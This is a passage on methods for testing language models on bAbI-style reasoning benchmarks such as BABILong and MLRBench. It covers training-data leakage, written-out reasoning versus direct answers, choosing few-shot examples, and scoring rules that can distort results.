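The new-room test suits pretrained language models, whose training has already covered the word "library". A network trained only on bAbI doesn't have that word in its vocabulary, so its test should instead use combinations of familiar words that were left out of training. For example, the training data could leave out every story in which the milk ends up in the garden, and the test could use only those stories.

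### Testing a pretrained language model

A tester can't fully know what a language model was trained on. The bAbI files have been public since 2015, so a model may have seen the test questions and their answers during training. Generated benchmarks avoid such leakage only if the tester generates new stories. Kuratov and colleagues call these benchmarks immune to it, but their own ready-made files are public too. MLRBench starts from the original English stories, so its claim to resist leakage is also doubtful, at least for English.

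A simple control is to run the same model on the public test set and on 1,000 new stories generated with the same settings. At about 90% accuracy, chance would produce a gap of more than 2.7 percentage points only about one time in twenty. A larger gap in favor of the public set suggests that it was in the model's training data, provided the new stories are as difficult as the originals.

The tester also has to decide whether the model may write out its reasoning. Das and colleagues, citing Yang and colleagues, report that GPT-3 got 60.8% on task 2 from examples alone and 72.2% when the examples included written-out reasoning. This advantage can disappear in long texts. Averaged over MLRBench's seven languages, models without padding scored 59.8% with written reasoning and 51.3% with direct answers, but at 128,000 tokens they scored 25.3% with written reasoning and 31.7% with direct answers.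 (Hengle and colleagues describe the fall from 59.8% to 25.3% as a 95% loss, but it is 58%.) Reports should include both conditions to distinguish what the model can do internally from what it can do when it stores intermediate results in text.

Worked examples in the prompt show the model the answer format and can also show it what a relevant sentence looks like. This may be why they helped more in padded stories. In MLRBench, examples raised average accuracy by less than one point without padding and by almost seven points at 16,000 tokens. Hengle and colleagues chose the examples that most resembled each test question. Choosing examples this way is risky on bAbI because many training and test items are nearly identical, so a similar example may contain the answer's whole pattern. Using the same examples for every question avoids this problem. The tester should try several numbers of examples,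 including zero.

Scoring rules can shift results. MLRBench accepts an answer if the correct word appears anywhere in the model's output. Under such a rule, a model that lists every color would pass induction. If a program matches letters instead of whole words, "none" also counts as correct when the answer is "one". Gemini 1.5 Pro's content filter blocked up to 14% of the fact-lookup requests in BABILong's longer texts. Kuratov and colleagues excluded these requests when calculating accuracy for their main comparison, so the remaining questions may not be a fair sample.

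A formatting problem could also explain some very low scores. Across the models in BABILong, median accuracy without padding was 99% on fact lookup, 64% with two supporting facts, 38% with three, and 28% on counting. The counting median is below the 48% chance level, but reaching that level by guessing requires knowing the most common answer, which a model can't learn from only a few examples. Path-finding and basic deduction were the other two hardest tasks.

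These medians describe models released no later than 2024, and MLRBench's single model also dates from that year, so the results are no guide to the models of late 2026. A current model needs fresh runs on all four hard tasks, first without padding, so that a failure at 128,000 tokens isn't confused with one that already occurs in a five-sentence story.
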